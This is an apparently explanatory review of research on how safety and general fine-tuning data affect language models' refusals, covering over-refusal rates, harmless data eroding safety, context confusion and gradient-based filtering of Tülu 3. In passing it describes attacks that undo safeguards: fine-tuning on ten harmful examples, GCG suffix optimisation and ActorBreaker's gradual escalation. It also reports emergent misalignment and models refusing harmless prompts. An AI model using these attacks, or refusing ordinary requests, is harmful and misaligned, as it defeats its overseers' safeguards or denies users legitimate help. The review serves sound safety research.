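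A better test varied how closely the rewrites resembled the harmful requests. With the closest rewrites, the model refused 21.1% of everyday requests. With looser ones, which dropped one or more details, it refused 54.6% and then 60.3%, about as many as with Alpaca, while attack success fell from 8.0% to about 4%. Harmless examples thus seem to prevent more over-refusal when they resemble requests the model is learning to refuse, but they may also make some harmful requests harder for it to recognize.

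Lookalikes make the safety share harder to interpret. A developer who adds 1,000 lookalikes to 1,000 refusals might count all 2,000 examples as safety data. The reported safety share would rise, even though refusals would make up a smaller share of the training data.

### Separating number from share

A simple model shows what each kind of experiment can measure. Let y be the attack success rate or the over-refusal rate, and suppose that

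y = a + b log n_s + c log n_g

where n_s and n_g are the numbers of safety and general examples. If only the number of safety examples matters, c is zero. If only the share matters, and the safety set is small, y depends on the ratio n_s / n_g, so c equals −b.

Changing only the general data measures c, while changing only the safety data, as in the Alpaca sweep of Bianchi and colleagues, measures b. When the total is fixed, changing the share of safety data changes both terms. *GR-SAP*, for instance, found that 10% safety data was enough to preserve safety, but that finding doesn't show whether a developer should add more safety examples when the total grows.

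*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* suggests that c isn't zero for attack success, since safety fell while the number of safety examples stayed the same. This is evidence that the number of safety examples isn't the only factor, but it doesn't establish that their share of the data is what matters. Suppose tripling the general data raises attack success by 2 points. If only share matters, tripling the safety data as well should lower attack success by 2 points, back to its original level. If it lowers attack success by 6 points instead, the number of safety examples matters beyond its effect on their share.

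To find out, researchers need to combine several sizes of safety set with several sizes of general set and test every combination in the same way. The results can also show whether the effect of general data depends on the size of the safety set, contrary to the simple model's assumption.

In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) varied the amounts of specialised and general data separately, though with mathematics and code rather than safety data. They trained LLaMA models on increasing amounts of mathematics and code, alongside either all of ShareGPT or 1/64 of it, about 1,500 conversations. With the same amount of mathematics data, mathematics scores were almost identical in the two settings, despite a 64-fold difference in the ratio of mathematics to general data. The amount of mathematics and code data also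 had little effect on conversational ability. They conclude that the amount of data matters more than the ratio.

Code was an exception, because the same amount of code data gave different results depending on how much of ShareGPT the model trained on. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the code already in ShareGPT, which differs in format and content from their code dataset. When they removed conversations about code and mathematics from ShareGPT, the abilities interfered less with one another.

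Refusal is probably more like code than mathematics in this respect, because general data teaches models to comply. The ratio of safety data to general data may matter more for refusal, although Dong and colleagues included no safety data in their experiments. However, a 2025 study of data poisoning found that a nearly constant number of planted documents can alter models of different sizes, which offers some support for the view that the absolute number of examples matters.

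Manacá's developers conclude that the general fraction of the mix matters more than the amount of any one component. Their scan can't support this, because the number of general examples rose along with their share. Their earlier rounds allow a better, though rough, comparison. The round before v2 had about 49% general data and roughly 400 examples in total. Over-refusal then nearly doubled to 50% in v2, so it must have been a little above 25% before. In v3, with about 50% general data and 3,384 examples, it was 23.5%. Over-refusal was therefore about the same in two mixes with almost the same general share, although one was about eight times larger.

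This is what we would expect if the share of safety data matters. However, the test had only 34 requests, so it could have missed a large difference. The refusals in v3 were also more varied, because they came from 465 harmful requests, compared with 50 in the earlier round. Finally, Manacá is a small model, and small models may need a larger safety share than bigger ones.

The quality of the safety examples can matter more than the amount of safety or general data. *DataRx* (2026) mixed safety examples into mathematics training for three chat models. Raising the share of examples from the BeaverTails dataset made the models less safe, possibly because many of the examples were noisy. A small amount of data from another dataset, Aegis, greatly reduced attack success, but adding more sometimes raised it again. The researchers suspect that the selected examples covered too few kinds of risk,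 so the models learned those too narrowly.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) varied both the number of harmful requests (8, 16, 24, 48, 96 or 128) and the number of harmless requests for each harmful one (1, 2, 5 or 10). The researchers trained two small reasoning models on all 24 combinations, using two methods. One was SFT on the model's own safe responses. The other, which they preferred, taught the model to imitate its own behavior under a safety instruction, and it did better in 46 of 48 comparisons.

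The grid doesn't settle the question of number and share, because its results are composite scores. Each score is 1 minus the average of three measures of harmful compliance and two of over-refusal. A model that becomes less safe but refuses fewer harmless requests can keep the same score.

A related experiment shows that a stable composite score can hide large variation in how often a model refuses harmless requests. The researchers kept a set of 96 harmful requests fixed and used 96, 192, 480 or 960 harmless ones. With the strongest safety instruction, the composite score of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 84.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. But its refusal rate on one set of harmless requests averaged 23.5%, with a standard deviation of 18.4 points.

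## General fine-tuning that comes after safety training

When a company fine-tunes a released chat model for its own task, no later safety training repairs any damage to the model's refusals. The model's safety then depends on how much the new data disrupts those refusals and on what other data the company mixes in.

### Harmless data that weakens refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) were the first to show clearly that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training. They took two models that already refused harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and fine-tuned each for one epoch on Alpaca (about 52,000 examples in the public version) or Dolly (about 15,000). They also fine-tuned Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of questions and answers about images.

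They tested each model on 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share that scored 5.

| Later data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

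(The starting rates differ because each dataset has its own standard system prompt, which the researchers also used in testing.)

A deliberate attack that trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on just ten harmful examples did far more damage, raising its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. But a developer who trains on Alpaca, unlike an attacker, has no reason to expect any change in safety.

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, but more epochs did not always. In both models, safety declined more on malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than on other topics. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety data may have covered these topics less well.

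Later studies found the same effect with narrower tasks. In *GR-SAP*, Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful answers to WildJailbreak prompts rose from 10.5% to 22.9% during training on school mathematics problems. *DataRx* fine-tuned three chat models on seven tasks, including translation and medical questions. A learning rate of 0.0002 damaged safety more than 0.00002 in all three models and on most tasks. The higher rate also usually gave better task results, so a developer who tunes only for the task may choose it. For this reason, *DataRx* disputes an earlier conclusion that ordinary users are unlikely to make a model harmful by accident.

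Some models stay much safer than others after general fine-tuning. In *GR-SAP*, OLMo-2 gave harmful answers to about 1% of test prompts after training on five tasks with no added safety data, compared with 46% for Mistral.

Hsiung and colleagues did the safety training themselves, so their results allow an estimate of how much of its effect remains after general fine-tuning. The table shows the share of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B at each stage, including a version trained without safety examples.

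| Earlier safety examples | Before later training | After Alpaca | After chat summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 55.3% | 55.7% |
| 1,000, chosen at random | 21.7% | 56.3% | 48.7% |
| 5,000, chosen at random | 6.7% | 41.3% | 36.7% |
| About 7,700 | 3.3% | 32.3% | 29.7% |

Fine-tuning on Alpaca eliminated the benefit of 1,000 safety examples. The model trained on 7,700 kept part of its advantage over the model trained on none, but the gap shrank from 60 points to 23. The rate of harmful answers rose by 29 to 35 points in all three safety-trained models. A larger safety set therefore left the model safer mainly because its rate started lower, and did little to reduce the rise.

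### Similarity to the original safety data

Hsiung and colleagues investigated why fine-tuning on some harmless data weakens safety training so much. They sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters based on Llama-2-7B-Chat's internal representations of the examples, then fine-tuned the model on 100 examples from a cluster of requests for lists. According to a later version of their paper, harmful answers rose from 0% to 56.3%, compared with 40.7% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples that an earlier search had selected for their resemblance to harmful data.

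One hypothesis is that later data weakens safety training most when the model represents it much as it represents the original safety data. Under this hypothesis, the safety training covers a narrow range of representations, and similar new data overwrites it.

To test this, they varied the safety data, starting with 7,774 harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset and answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat. They ran each prompt and its answer through a chat model with no safety training and recorded the final layer's activity at the end of the answer. They then compared this with the same measurement for examples from the later task, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

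They then built safety sets from the most similar pairs, the least similar pairs or a random selection, trained a model with each set and fine-tuned it on the later task. These are the resulting rates of harmful answers:

| Model and later data | Safety examples | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Alpaca | 1,000 | 48.3% | 56.3% | 45.3% |
| 7B, Alpaca | 5,000 | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
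| 7B, chat summaries | 1,000 | 55.0% | 48.7% | 47.7% |
| 7B, chat summaries | 5,000 | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| 13B, Alpaca | 1,000 | 56.0% | 59.3% | 50.3% |
| 13B, Alpaca | 5,000 | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| 13B, chat summaries | 1,000 | 85.7% | 80.0% | 77.0% |
| 13B, chat summaries | 5,000 | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |

The least similar set gave the safest model in all eight rows, which is unlikely to be chance. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the published percentages suggest about 300 test prompts, and with that many, two rates near 50% could easily differ by eight points by chance. Random sets should also fall between the other two, but they did worst in three of the four Alpaca rows.

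The largest difference in the table, 10.3 points, is for the 13-billion-parameter model with 5,000 safety examples and chat summaries. But the 13-billion-parameter models trained on the most similar sets were already less safe before the later fine-tuning, with an average rate of 16.7% against 10.3%, so more than half of the difference may predate it. The comparison is cleaner for the 7-billion-parameter model with 5,000 safety examples, because its starting rates were almost equal, at 7.0% and 6.7%. When the researchers also added some safety examples to Alpaca, the final rates were 27.7% and 17.3%.

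The design could hide some of the effect, because the "most similar" and "least similar" sets each contained 5,000 of the same 7,774 examples and so shared at least 2,226. It could also exaggerate the role of similarity. The later version shows that similarity scores were tightly bunched in the most similar sets and more spread out in the least similar ones. The least similar sets may therefore have been more varied, and variety could protect safety by itself.

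### Two small stages in either order

Later training can also make a model refuse too much. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained three chat models on two refusal datasets. The knowledge set trains a model to decline questions it can't answer reliably, and the safety set trains it to refuse harmful requests but not harmless ones. They trained on the two sets in both orders, and shuffled together in a single run.

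The three percentages in each cell below are accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test, accuracy on school mathematics, and the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the model refused.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 63 / 66 / 26 | 69 / 63 / 35 | 71 / 48 / 83 |
| Knowledge, then safety | 62 / 67 / 15 | 70 / 70 / 18 | 70 / 52 / 32 |
| Safety, then knowledge | 47 / 35 / 75 | 61 / 60 / 66 | 60 / 45 / 84 |
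| Both shuffled together | 55 / 52 / 16 | 64 / 62 / 22 | 62 / 46 / 36 |

All three arrangements used the same examples, so neither the number of safety examples nor their share of the data can explain the differences. Putting safety last preserved general ability best in every model. Llama's scores fell by 16 points on MMLU and 30 on mathematics when knowledge came last.

Son and colleagues suggest that safety training first made the models less willing to answer overall, before knowledge training could make their refusals selective. Their results from using each stage alone point to a simpler explanation, that the last stage largely determines how readily a model refuses. Llama refused 60% of harmless prompts after knowledge training alone and 12% after safety training alone, and both rates were close to those it showed when the same stage came last.

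Excessive refusal may also explain some of the lost ability. Knowledge training alone cut Llama's mathematics score from 66% to 42%, and safety training afterward raised it to 67%. The safety data is unlikely to have retaught the model mathematics, but it could have reduced its refusals.

### Adding safety examples to the later data

A company that fine-tunes a safety-trained model usually can't repeat the safety training afterward, but it can mix safety examples into its fine-tuning data. Qi and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo with examples from the safety set of Bianchi and colleagues. Fine-tuning on Alpaca alone produced highly harmful answers 31.8% of the time. Adding 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples lowered that rate to 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1%, respectively. All three rates were still far above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning, and using 1,000 examples instead of 250 made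 no clear difference.

Safety examples had a much larger effect in a small dataset. Adding 100 of them to 100 harmful examples lowered the rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. The share of safety examples may matter more than their number, since it was 50% here and only about 2% in the largest Alpaca mix, but the runs also differed in length and in how much damage there was to prevent. Both runs ended at a rate of about 22%, so it's also possible that these safety examples can't lower the rate much further.

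Hsiung and colleagues added safety examples equal to 3% of each later dataset, or about 1,600 for Alpaca and 500 for the chat summaries. In the model already trained on 7,700 safety examples, this reduced harmful answers from 32.3% to 21.7% after Alpaca, and from 29.7% to 2.7% after the summaries. The same share worked much better with the summaries, even though it meant fewer safety examples, so the rest of the data must also matter. One possible reason is that a harmful request looks more like an Alpaca instruction than like a chat to summarize, so learning to summarize may interfere less with learning to refuse.

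### Safety examples from the model itself

Ideally, a company would add some of the model's original safety data to its fine-tuning data, but developers rarely publish it. *GR-SAP* replaces it with examples that the model generates. The model writes safety-related requests and then answers them. The method removes near-duplicates, off-topic requests and text that is unusually predictable or unpredictable. A separate safety classifier checks the answers, and the method rewrites unsafe ones.

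The study compared these examples with two public safety sets, Aegis and BeaverTails, each making up 10% of the fine-tuning data. The table gives the average share of harmful answers across five tasks and four safety tests.

| Safety data added | OLMo-2 | Llama-3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 6.3% | 16.4% | 45.5% |
| Aegis | 2.5% | 3.6% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| BeaverTails | 14.0% | 31.6% | 42.2% | 43.4% |
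| Generated by the model | 0.5% | 0.6% | 10.7% | 13.7% |

OLMo-2 is the only one of these models with published safety data. Adding that data gave a rate of 0.6%, about the same as adding the generated examples did. Task accuracy usually fell by less than a point, although Mistral lost nine points on one common-sense test. The study did not measure over-refusal, so some models may have become too cautious.

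Most of the benefit for Llama-3 came from rewriting the unsafe answers. Without filtering or rewriting, the generated examples left the rate at 5.9%, barely better than adding no examples. Discarding the unsafe answers lowered it to 5.0%, while rewriting them lowered it to 0.6%. The rewritten examples show the model how to answer requests it currently gets wrong, whereas its own safe answers mostly repeat what it already does.

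The study also varied the share of safety data from 0% to 30% while keeping the total amount of data fixed. A 10% share greatly reduced harmful answers, but larger shares often made them more common. After mathematics training, Llama-3's rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak was 0.9% with a 10% share and 8.1% with a 30% share.

This is surprising in light of the study's own theory. Its upper limit on the loss of safety includes a term proportional to

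(1 − r) / r

where r is the safety share. This term falls from 9 at a 10% share to 2.3 at 30%, and the other terms don't depend on r. The actual loss can rise while staying under a falling limit, so the results don't contradict the theory, but the theory doesn't explain them either.

The researchers suggest that too much generated data adds noise. Another possibility is that the useful examples, those with rewritten answers, run out. The method is meant to take half of its safety examples from this group, but they usually make up less than 10% of what the model generates. A larger safety share may therefore need more of the ordinary examples, which did little for Llama-3 on their own.

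### Which safety examples help

BeaverTails made three of the four models less safe in that comparison, and it also made Llama-3 less safe in *DataRx*, with much less data. *DataRx* added one safety example for every 100 task examples, or roughly 70 to 100 safety examples in total. Llama-3's average attack success rate rose from 20.2% to 59.2% when those examples were chosen at random from BeaverTails, but fell to 7.5% when they were chosen at random from Aegis.

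The problem seems to be BeaverTails' answers, because its requests work well with other answers. Hsiung and colleagues paired BeaverTails prompts with answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat, and training on 7,700 of these pairs made their model much safer. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* used GPT-4o mini to write refusals for the harmful requests in BeaverTails. Training on these refusals lowered attack success more than training on pairs labeled safe in BeaverTails.

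That study looked more closely at what makes a safety example useful. It sorted the safety set of Bianchi and colleagues into four kinds of example: refusals of harmful requests, safe information given in response to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, and ordinary helpful answers. The harmless requests in the set include "Demonstrate how to cook something." In tests that added 50 examples of one kind to 20,000 Alpaca examples, refusals of harmful requests improved safety the most.

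The study then selected only such refusals and spread them evenly across categories of harm. These are the attack success rates for Llama-2-7B:

| Safety examples added | Random | Refusals spread across harm categories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Linear interpolation between the random results suggests that 150 selected examples worked about as well as 200 random ones. With 1,000 examples, selection's advantage was less than a point. Llama-2-7B is not a chat model and had little safety training to lose, so these runs mostly show how to teach refusal efficiently. Selection also slightly improved models that had already learned to refuse.

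*DataRx* chooses safety examples according to what a particular model lacks. It starts with 100 refusals and 100 harmful answers, and averages the model's internal activity over each group. An answer's refusal score is its similarity to the refusal average minus its similarity to the harmful average. For each candidate example, the method compares the refusal's score with that of the model's own answer to the same request. It selects the examples with the largest gaps, where the model comes closest to complying.

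The table compares this method with others at the same 1% level. Each cell gives the average attack success rate with BeaverTails, then with Aegis.

| Examples added | Llama-3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| Random | 59.2% / 7.5% | 50.1% / 13.8% | 88.3% / 37.8% |
| Longest answers | 50.2% / 53.7% | 56.7% / 57.3% | 86.4% / 83.1% |
| Refusals spread across harm categories | 27.9% / 6.0% | 22.7% / 5.7% | 71.7% / 32.9% |
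| Largest gaps (DataRx) | 13.7% / 4.3% | 12.3% / 4.6% | 62.4% / 30.0% |

With BeaverTails, much of the improvement over random selection came from choosing refusals. For Llama-3, selecting refusals across harm categories accounts for 31 of the 46 points between random selection and DataRx, and choosing by gap added another 14. Selection can matter a lot even within a good dataset, since choosing the longest answers from Aegis made it harmful instead of protective.

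A simpler test in the same study supports the idea of targeting a model's weaknesses. The researchers divided harmful requests into those the model refused and those it answered, then paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal. Training on the requests it had answered made all three models safer than training on those it had refused. In mathematics training, however, safer models generally also refused more of XSTest's harmless prompts.

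### Misbehavior that general safety data does not reach

All of these methods assume that the later data weakens refusals and that training on more refusals can restore them. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) describe a different problem in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*: a model can learn behavior that is appropriate in the training data and then apply it in contexts where it isn't.

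The researchers trained four chat models, two Llama and two Qwen, with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters. Each training set had about 1,000 questions and answers written by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. One set, for example, includes advice to keep and share research data so that others can check the results. The matching test covers situations such as handling the personal data of an app's users, where following the same advice would violate their privacy. Another model scored the test answers from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted answers that scored 70 or more as misaligned.

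| What the training data describes | What the test asks about | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing animals by sex in breeding | Equal treatment of men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Sharing research data and open-source code | Users' private data | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Dangerous acts by animals or soldiers | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

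(The ranges cover the four models.)

Bakman and colleagues call this context confusion. The effect appeared mostly on the matching test. On XSTest's harmless prompts, for instance, no model gave misaligned answers more than 1.6% of the time. A developer who ran only general safety tests could easily miss the problem, and a filter that checked each training example separately would find nothing wrong.

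They then tried the usual remedy on the privacy task, mixing the 1,000 research-data examples with general safety data. In some runs, they added 500 to 4,000 question-and-answer pairs labeled safe in PKU-SafeRLHF-QA, so safety examples made up as much as 80% of the training data. In another, they added all 2,483 examples from the safety set of Bianchi and colleagues. Neither dataset reliably reduced the misaligned answers, and adding more examples didn't steadily help.

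Examples from the affected area worked much better. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol write appropriate answers to the privacy questions, added 10 to 250 of these examples to the training data, and tested the models on the remaining questions. With 50 examples, less than 5% of the data, the rate of misaligned answers fell to about what it was before fine-tuning.

| Added to 1,000 research-data examples | Share of training data | Effect on misaligned privacy answers |
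|---|---|---|
| 4,000 general safety examples | 80% | No reliable reduction |
| 50 privacy examples | 4.8% | Back to about the original rate |

The outcome here depended on what the general safety examples covered, not on their number or share. They didn't cover the situation where the model was going wrong. An app developer who asks what to do with user data isn't making a harmful request, so training the model to refuse harmful requests is unlikely to change its answer much. In the gradient terms used earlier, training steps that lower the loss on general safety examples may barely change the loss on good privacy answers. Even a safety set with many privacy examples might not help if they all show someone asking for another person's secrets.

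This doesn't contradict the finding by Zong and colleagues that a model could refuse privacy-related requests without any privacy examples in its safety set. Their model had already learned to refuse and had to apply that to a new topic. In context confusion, the model has to learn that the advice it gives researchers is wrong for app developers, and the refusals in a general safety set don't show this.

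The success with 50 examples is partly a best case, because the examples came from the same collection as the test questions, and real privacy questions would vary more. The developer would also need to know in advance which area was at risk, which Bakman and colleagues acknowledge could be difficult. They had similar success when they left the training data unchanged and included a few appropriate answers from the affected area in the prompt. A general instruction to pay attention to context worked much less well and sometimes made the Llama models worse.

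Similar wording explains only part of the effect. Rephrasing the test questions reduced misaligned answers but left them well above their original rate. The models' internal representations of training and test questions were almost as similar to each other as those of different training questions, and fine-tuning shifted both in similar directions. When the researchers made these representations less similar during training, misaligned answers fell in most cases. But the models also learned the training data slightly less well, which could account for some of the improvement.

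Ordinary instruction data can cause the same problem. Bakman and colleagues found 391 examples in Dolly where choosing between the options is appropriate, such as which vehicles to avoid if you don't want to risk a flat tire. They tested models on similar questions about people, such as which job applicants to avoid if you don't want an unreliable employee. The options included older, disabled and immigrant applicants. Models trained on these 391 examples gave more discriminatory answers than models trained on 391 random examples from Dolly.

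## Tracing the effect to single examples and internal states

Comparing whole datasets can show that ordinary data weakens refusals, but it can't show which examples are responsible or what changes inside the model. Researchers have studied these questions by estimating how each training example changes the weights and by comparing models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning.

### How training on one example affects another

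The gradient of an example's loss has one number for each weight in the model and points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Training moves the weights a small step the opposite way. The inner product (or dot product) of two gradients, which shows whether general and safety training conflict, can also be used to compare a single training example with another answer. Researchers calculate it by multiplying the two gradients' numbers for each weight and adding up the results.

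Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradient of the loss on an unsafe answer is (3, 1). A harmless training example has the gradient (2, 1), so the dot product is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. With a step size of 0.01, training on this example changes the weights by (−0.02, −0.01), and the total loss on the unsafe answer falls by about 0.07. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, the unsafe answer becomes about 7% more likely.

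| Training example | Gradient | Dot product with (3, 1) | Change in unsafe answer's loss | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 7 | −0.07 | 0.99 |
| B | (−1, 2) | −1 | +0.01 | −0.14 |
| C | (1, −3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (20, −50) | 10 | −0.10 | 0.06 |

Example B makes the unsafe answer slightly less likely, and C has no effect. D has the largest dot product because its gradient is very long, even though that gradient is almost at right angles to the unsafe one. Cosine similarity avoids this problem by dividing the dot product by the lengths of both gradients.

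*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a method called TracIn. It adds up the dot products from every step that used a particular training example, each multiplied by the step size. In a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, the estimated changes in loss correlated at 0.978 with the actual changes. Doing this at every step is too slow for large models, so the practical version uses a few saved checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, cautions that this shortcut may make the estimates less accurate.

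*What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) used gradients and internal activity to show that a small, harmless-looking part of an instruction dataset can cause much of the damage to a model's refusals.

### Filtering the Tülu 3 data

If a small part of the data causes most of the damage, developers could remove that part before training. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tried this on all 939,343 examples in the Tülu 3 fine-tuning mix.

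A full gradient has one number for each model weight, so storing one for every example would be impractical. Reddy and colleagues computed the gradients with a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and only for its last four blocks of layers. They compressed each layer's gradient to 64 numbers. Processing the whole dataset took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs.

The method was first tested on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on insecure code also starts giving harmful answers on unrelated topics. The test compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with those of the harmful answers. In models already trained on the insecure code, a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model and 60.4% for a Qwen model, compared with 50% by chance. Before that training, the figures were only 43.1% and 55.2%, so the link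 was hard to detect when a developer would want to filter the data.

SafeTulu, a filtered version of the Tülu 3 dataset, is the more practical test. To build it, Reddy and colleagues grouped 43,469 unsafe answers from the SafeRLHF dataset by their gradients and scored each Tülu 3 example by its similarity to these groups. They then removed the top-scoring 20%, about 188,000 examples.

They trained four models on SafeTulu and on four other versions of the data:

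- the full Tülu 3 mix
- the mix with a random 20% removed
- the mix with 20% removed by a language-model judge, which rated how unsafe each example looked
- the mix with 20% removed by the gradient filter of He and colleagues, which scores an example by its similarity to harmful answers minus its similarity to safe answers to the same requests

They repeated each run with three random seeds and tested the models with two attacks. GCG adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and adjusts the string to make the model more likely to comply. ActorBreaker begins a conversation with innocent-looking questions and gradually moves toward the harmful goal. Each cell below gives the attack success rate for GCG, then for ActorBreaker.

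| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | OLMo-2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tülu 3 | 47.7% / 43.0% | 38.0% / 42.7% | 48.3% / 47.0% | 11.7% / 41.7% |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0% / 41.7% | 40.0% / 43.3% | 48.0% / 46.0% | 9.7% / 43.7% |
| Language-model judge | 47.3% / 39.7% | 39.0% / 41.7% | 46.3% / 45.7% | 8.7% / 43.3% |
| Filter of He and colleagues | 46.3% / 42.0% | 35.3% / 43.3% | 49.0% / 46.7% | 9.3% / 41.3% |
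| SafeTulu | 37.0% / 36.3% | 30.3% / 39.7% | 41.3% / 43.3% | 7.0% / 37.7% |

SafeTulu gave the lowest attack success rate for every model and both attacks. For Qwen, GCG's success rate fell by 10.7 percentage points, which is the 22% relative reduction the paper reports. Randomly removing data raised the rate to 52.0%, so having less data can't explain the improvement.

The gain is less clear for Llama-3.1-8B, where removing examples at random produced 2.0 points of the 4.7-point drop. The ActorBreaker gains are also smaller, at 3 to 7 points, and some of those results varied a lot between seeds. The comparison doesn't include the models before fine-tuning, so it shows that SafeTulu is a safer training set than Tülu 3, but not how much of the models' original safety it preserves.

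The table below shows how the other results changed when SafeTulu replaced the full mix. Every row except the last shows the percentage of tasks done correctly.

| Test | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | OLMo-2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (knowledge) | 19.8 → 22.4 | 15.3 → 15.8 | 14.4 → 13.6 | 29.3 → 31.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 37.2 → 46.1 | 43.8 → 43.4 | 38.0 → 38.0 | 66.9 → 66.1 |
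| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 52.6 → 58.1 | 33.4 → 32.6 | 35.2 → 36.7 | 68.5 → 67.5 |
| MATH 500 (harder mathematics) | 26.3 → 32.7 | 14.3 → 14.7 | 9.9 → 9.1 | 40.0 → 41.7 |
| MBPP (programming) | 37.8 → 40.2 | 24.9 → 25.6 | 12.7 → 12.7 | 55.3 → 55.2 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 24.1 → 27.1 | 19.3 → 19.8 | 22.6 → 23.0 | 45.1 → 45.9 |
| OR-Bench (harmless prompts refused) | 65.3 → 65.1 | 70.9 → 67.1 | 49.5 → 51.1 | 68.6 → 66.5 |

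Removing a fifth of the data did little harm to the models' abilities. Qwen's large gains are probably not real. Its results with the full mix varied widely between seeds, and random removal raised its IFEval score almost as much, to 45.2%. Over-refusal barely changed, so the models' better resistance to attacks didn't come simply from refusing more of everything. But they still refused between half and two-thirds of OR-Bench's harmless prompts.

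### How much to remove

Reddy and colleagues also varied the amount removed, using Llama-3.2-1B. These are the success rates for GCG:

| Share removed | Language-model judge | Gradient filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

The two filters did about equally well up to 10%, given the variation between seeds. After that, the judge's removals made the model less safe, while the gradient filter kept helping until somewhere between 20% and 40%. Reddy and colleagues conclude that gradients identify more of the data that weakens safety, and that both filters eventually start removing examples that support it.

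Random tie-breaking may also explain the judge's poor result at 20%. The judge rated examples from 0 (safe) to 5, and a random draw broke ties at the cutoff. It removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of seven very different parts of Tülu 3, including mathematics, code and questions about tables. Reddy and colleagues see this as a sign that the judge's scores reflect only surface content. A simpler explanation is that nearly all of these examples scored 0 and the random draw removed about the same share of each part. If so, the judge flagged only about 5% of the whole dataset, and most removals at 20% were random. This would make the 20% comparison a poor test of judging examples by their content.

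### Which examples the filter removed

The gradient filter removed 39.4% of the examples from WildJailbreak and 41.0% of those from WildGuardMix, another source of safety data in Tülu 3. Since it removed only 20% of the mix overall, these sources' share of the data fell by about a quarter. The models resisted attacks better, although they had trained on fewer safety examples and these made up a smaller share of their data.

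Removing safety examples can't be the whole explanation, because the judge removed similar proportions of both sources without the same benefit. Both sources also contain harmless requests with helpful answers, and the study doesn't report how many of the removed examples were refusals. In one published pair from WildJailbreak, the filter removed a one-sentence refusal and kept a longer one that suggested a legal alternative. The removed WildJailbreak examples were 21% shorter than the kept ones.

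Refusals and unsafe answers deal with the same topics, so some of the similarity between their gradients may come from shared vocabulary. The filter of He and colleagues subtracts similarity to safe answers, which should remove some of this effect, but it did worse here.

Other patterns appeared within the general data. Each number is how often the filter removed examples with a given feature, relative to the average for that part of the mix.

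| Part of Tülu 3 | Feature | Relative removal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Error messages from Python code | 1.71 |
| Tasks written for invented people | "Write a Python function" | 1.74 |
| Tasks written for invented people | Modeling with calculus | 0.51 |
| Mathematics for invented people | Algebraic manipulation | 0.70 |
| School mathematics | Long repeating decimals | 0.36 |
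| Code Alpaca | General discussion of software design | 1.75 |
| Code Alpaca | Code that runs | 0.89 |
| WildChat (real conversations) | English | 1.46 |

Reddy and colleagues suggest that short, direct answers may strengthen a general habit of complying. The Code Alpaca results don't fit this well, because the filter removed runnable code less often than discussions of software design, even though the code is a more direct answer. Removed examples were also clearly shorter in only six of the eleven largest parts of the mix.

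They call these patterns suggestive because they didn't retrain models with one kind of example removed at a time. Removing only the mathematics examples with Python errors, for instance, would show whether those examples weaken refusals. They also used only one collection of unsafe answers to score the data and didn't test specific problems such as sycophancy.

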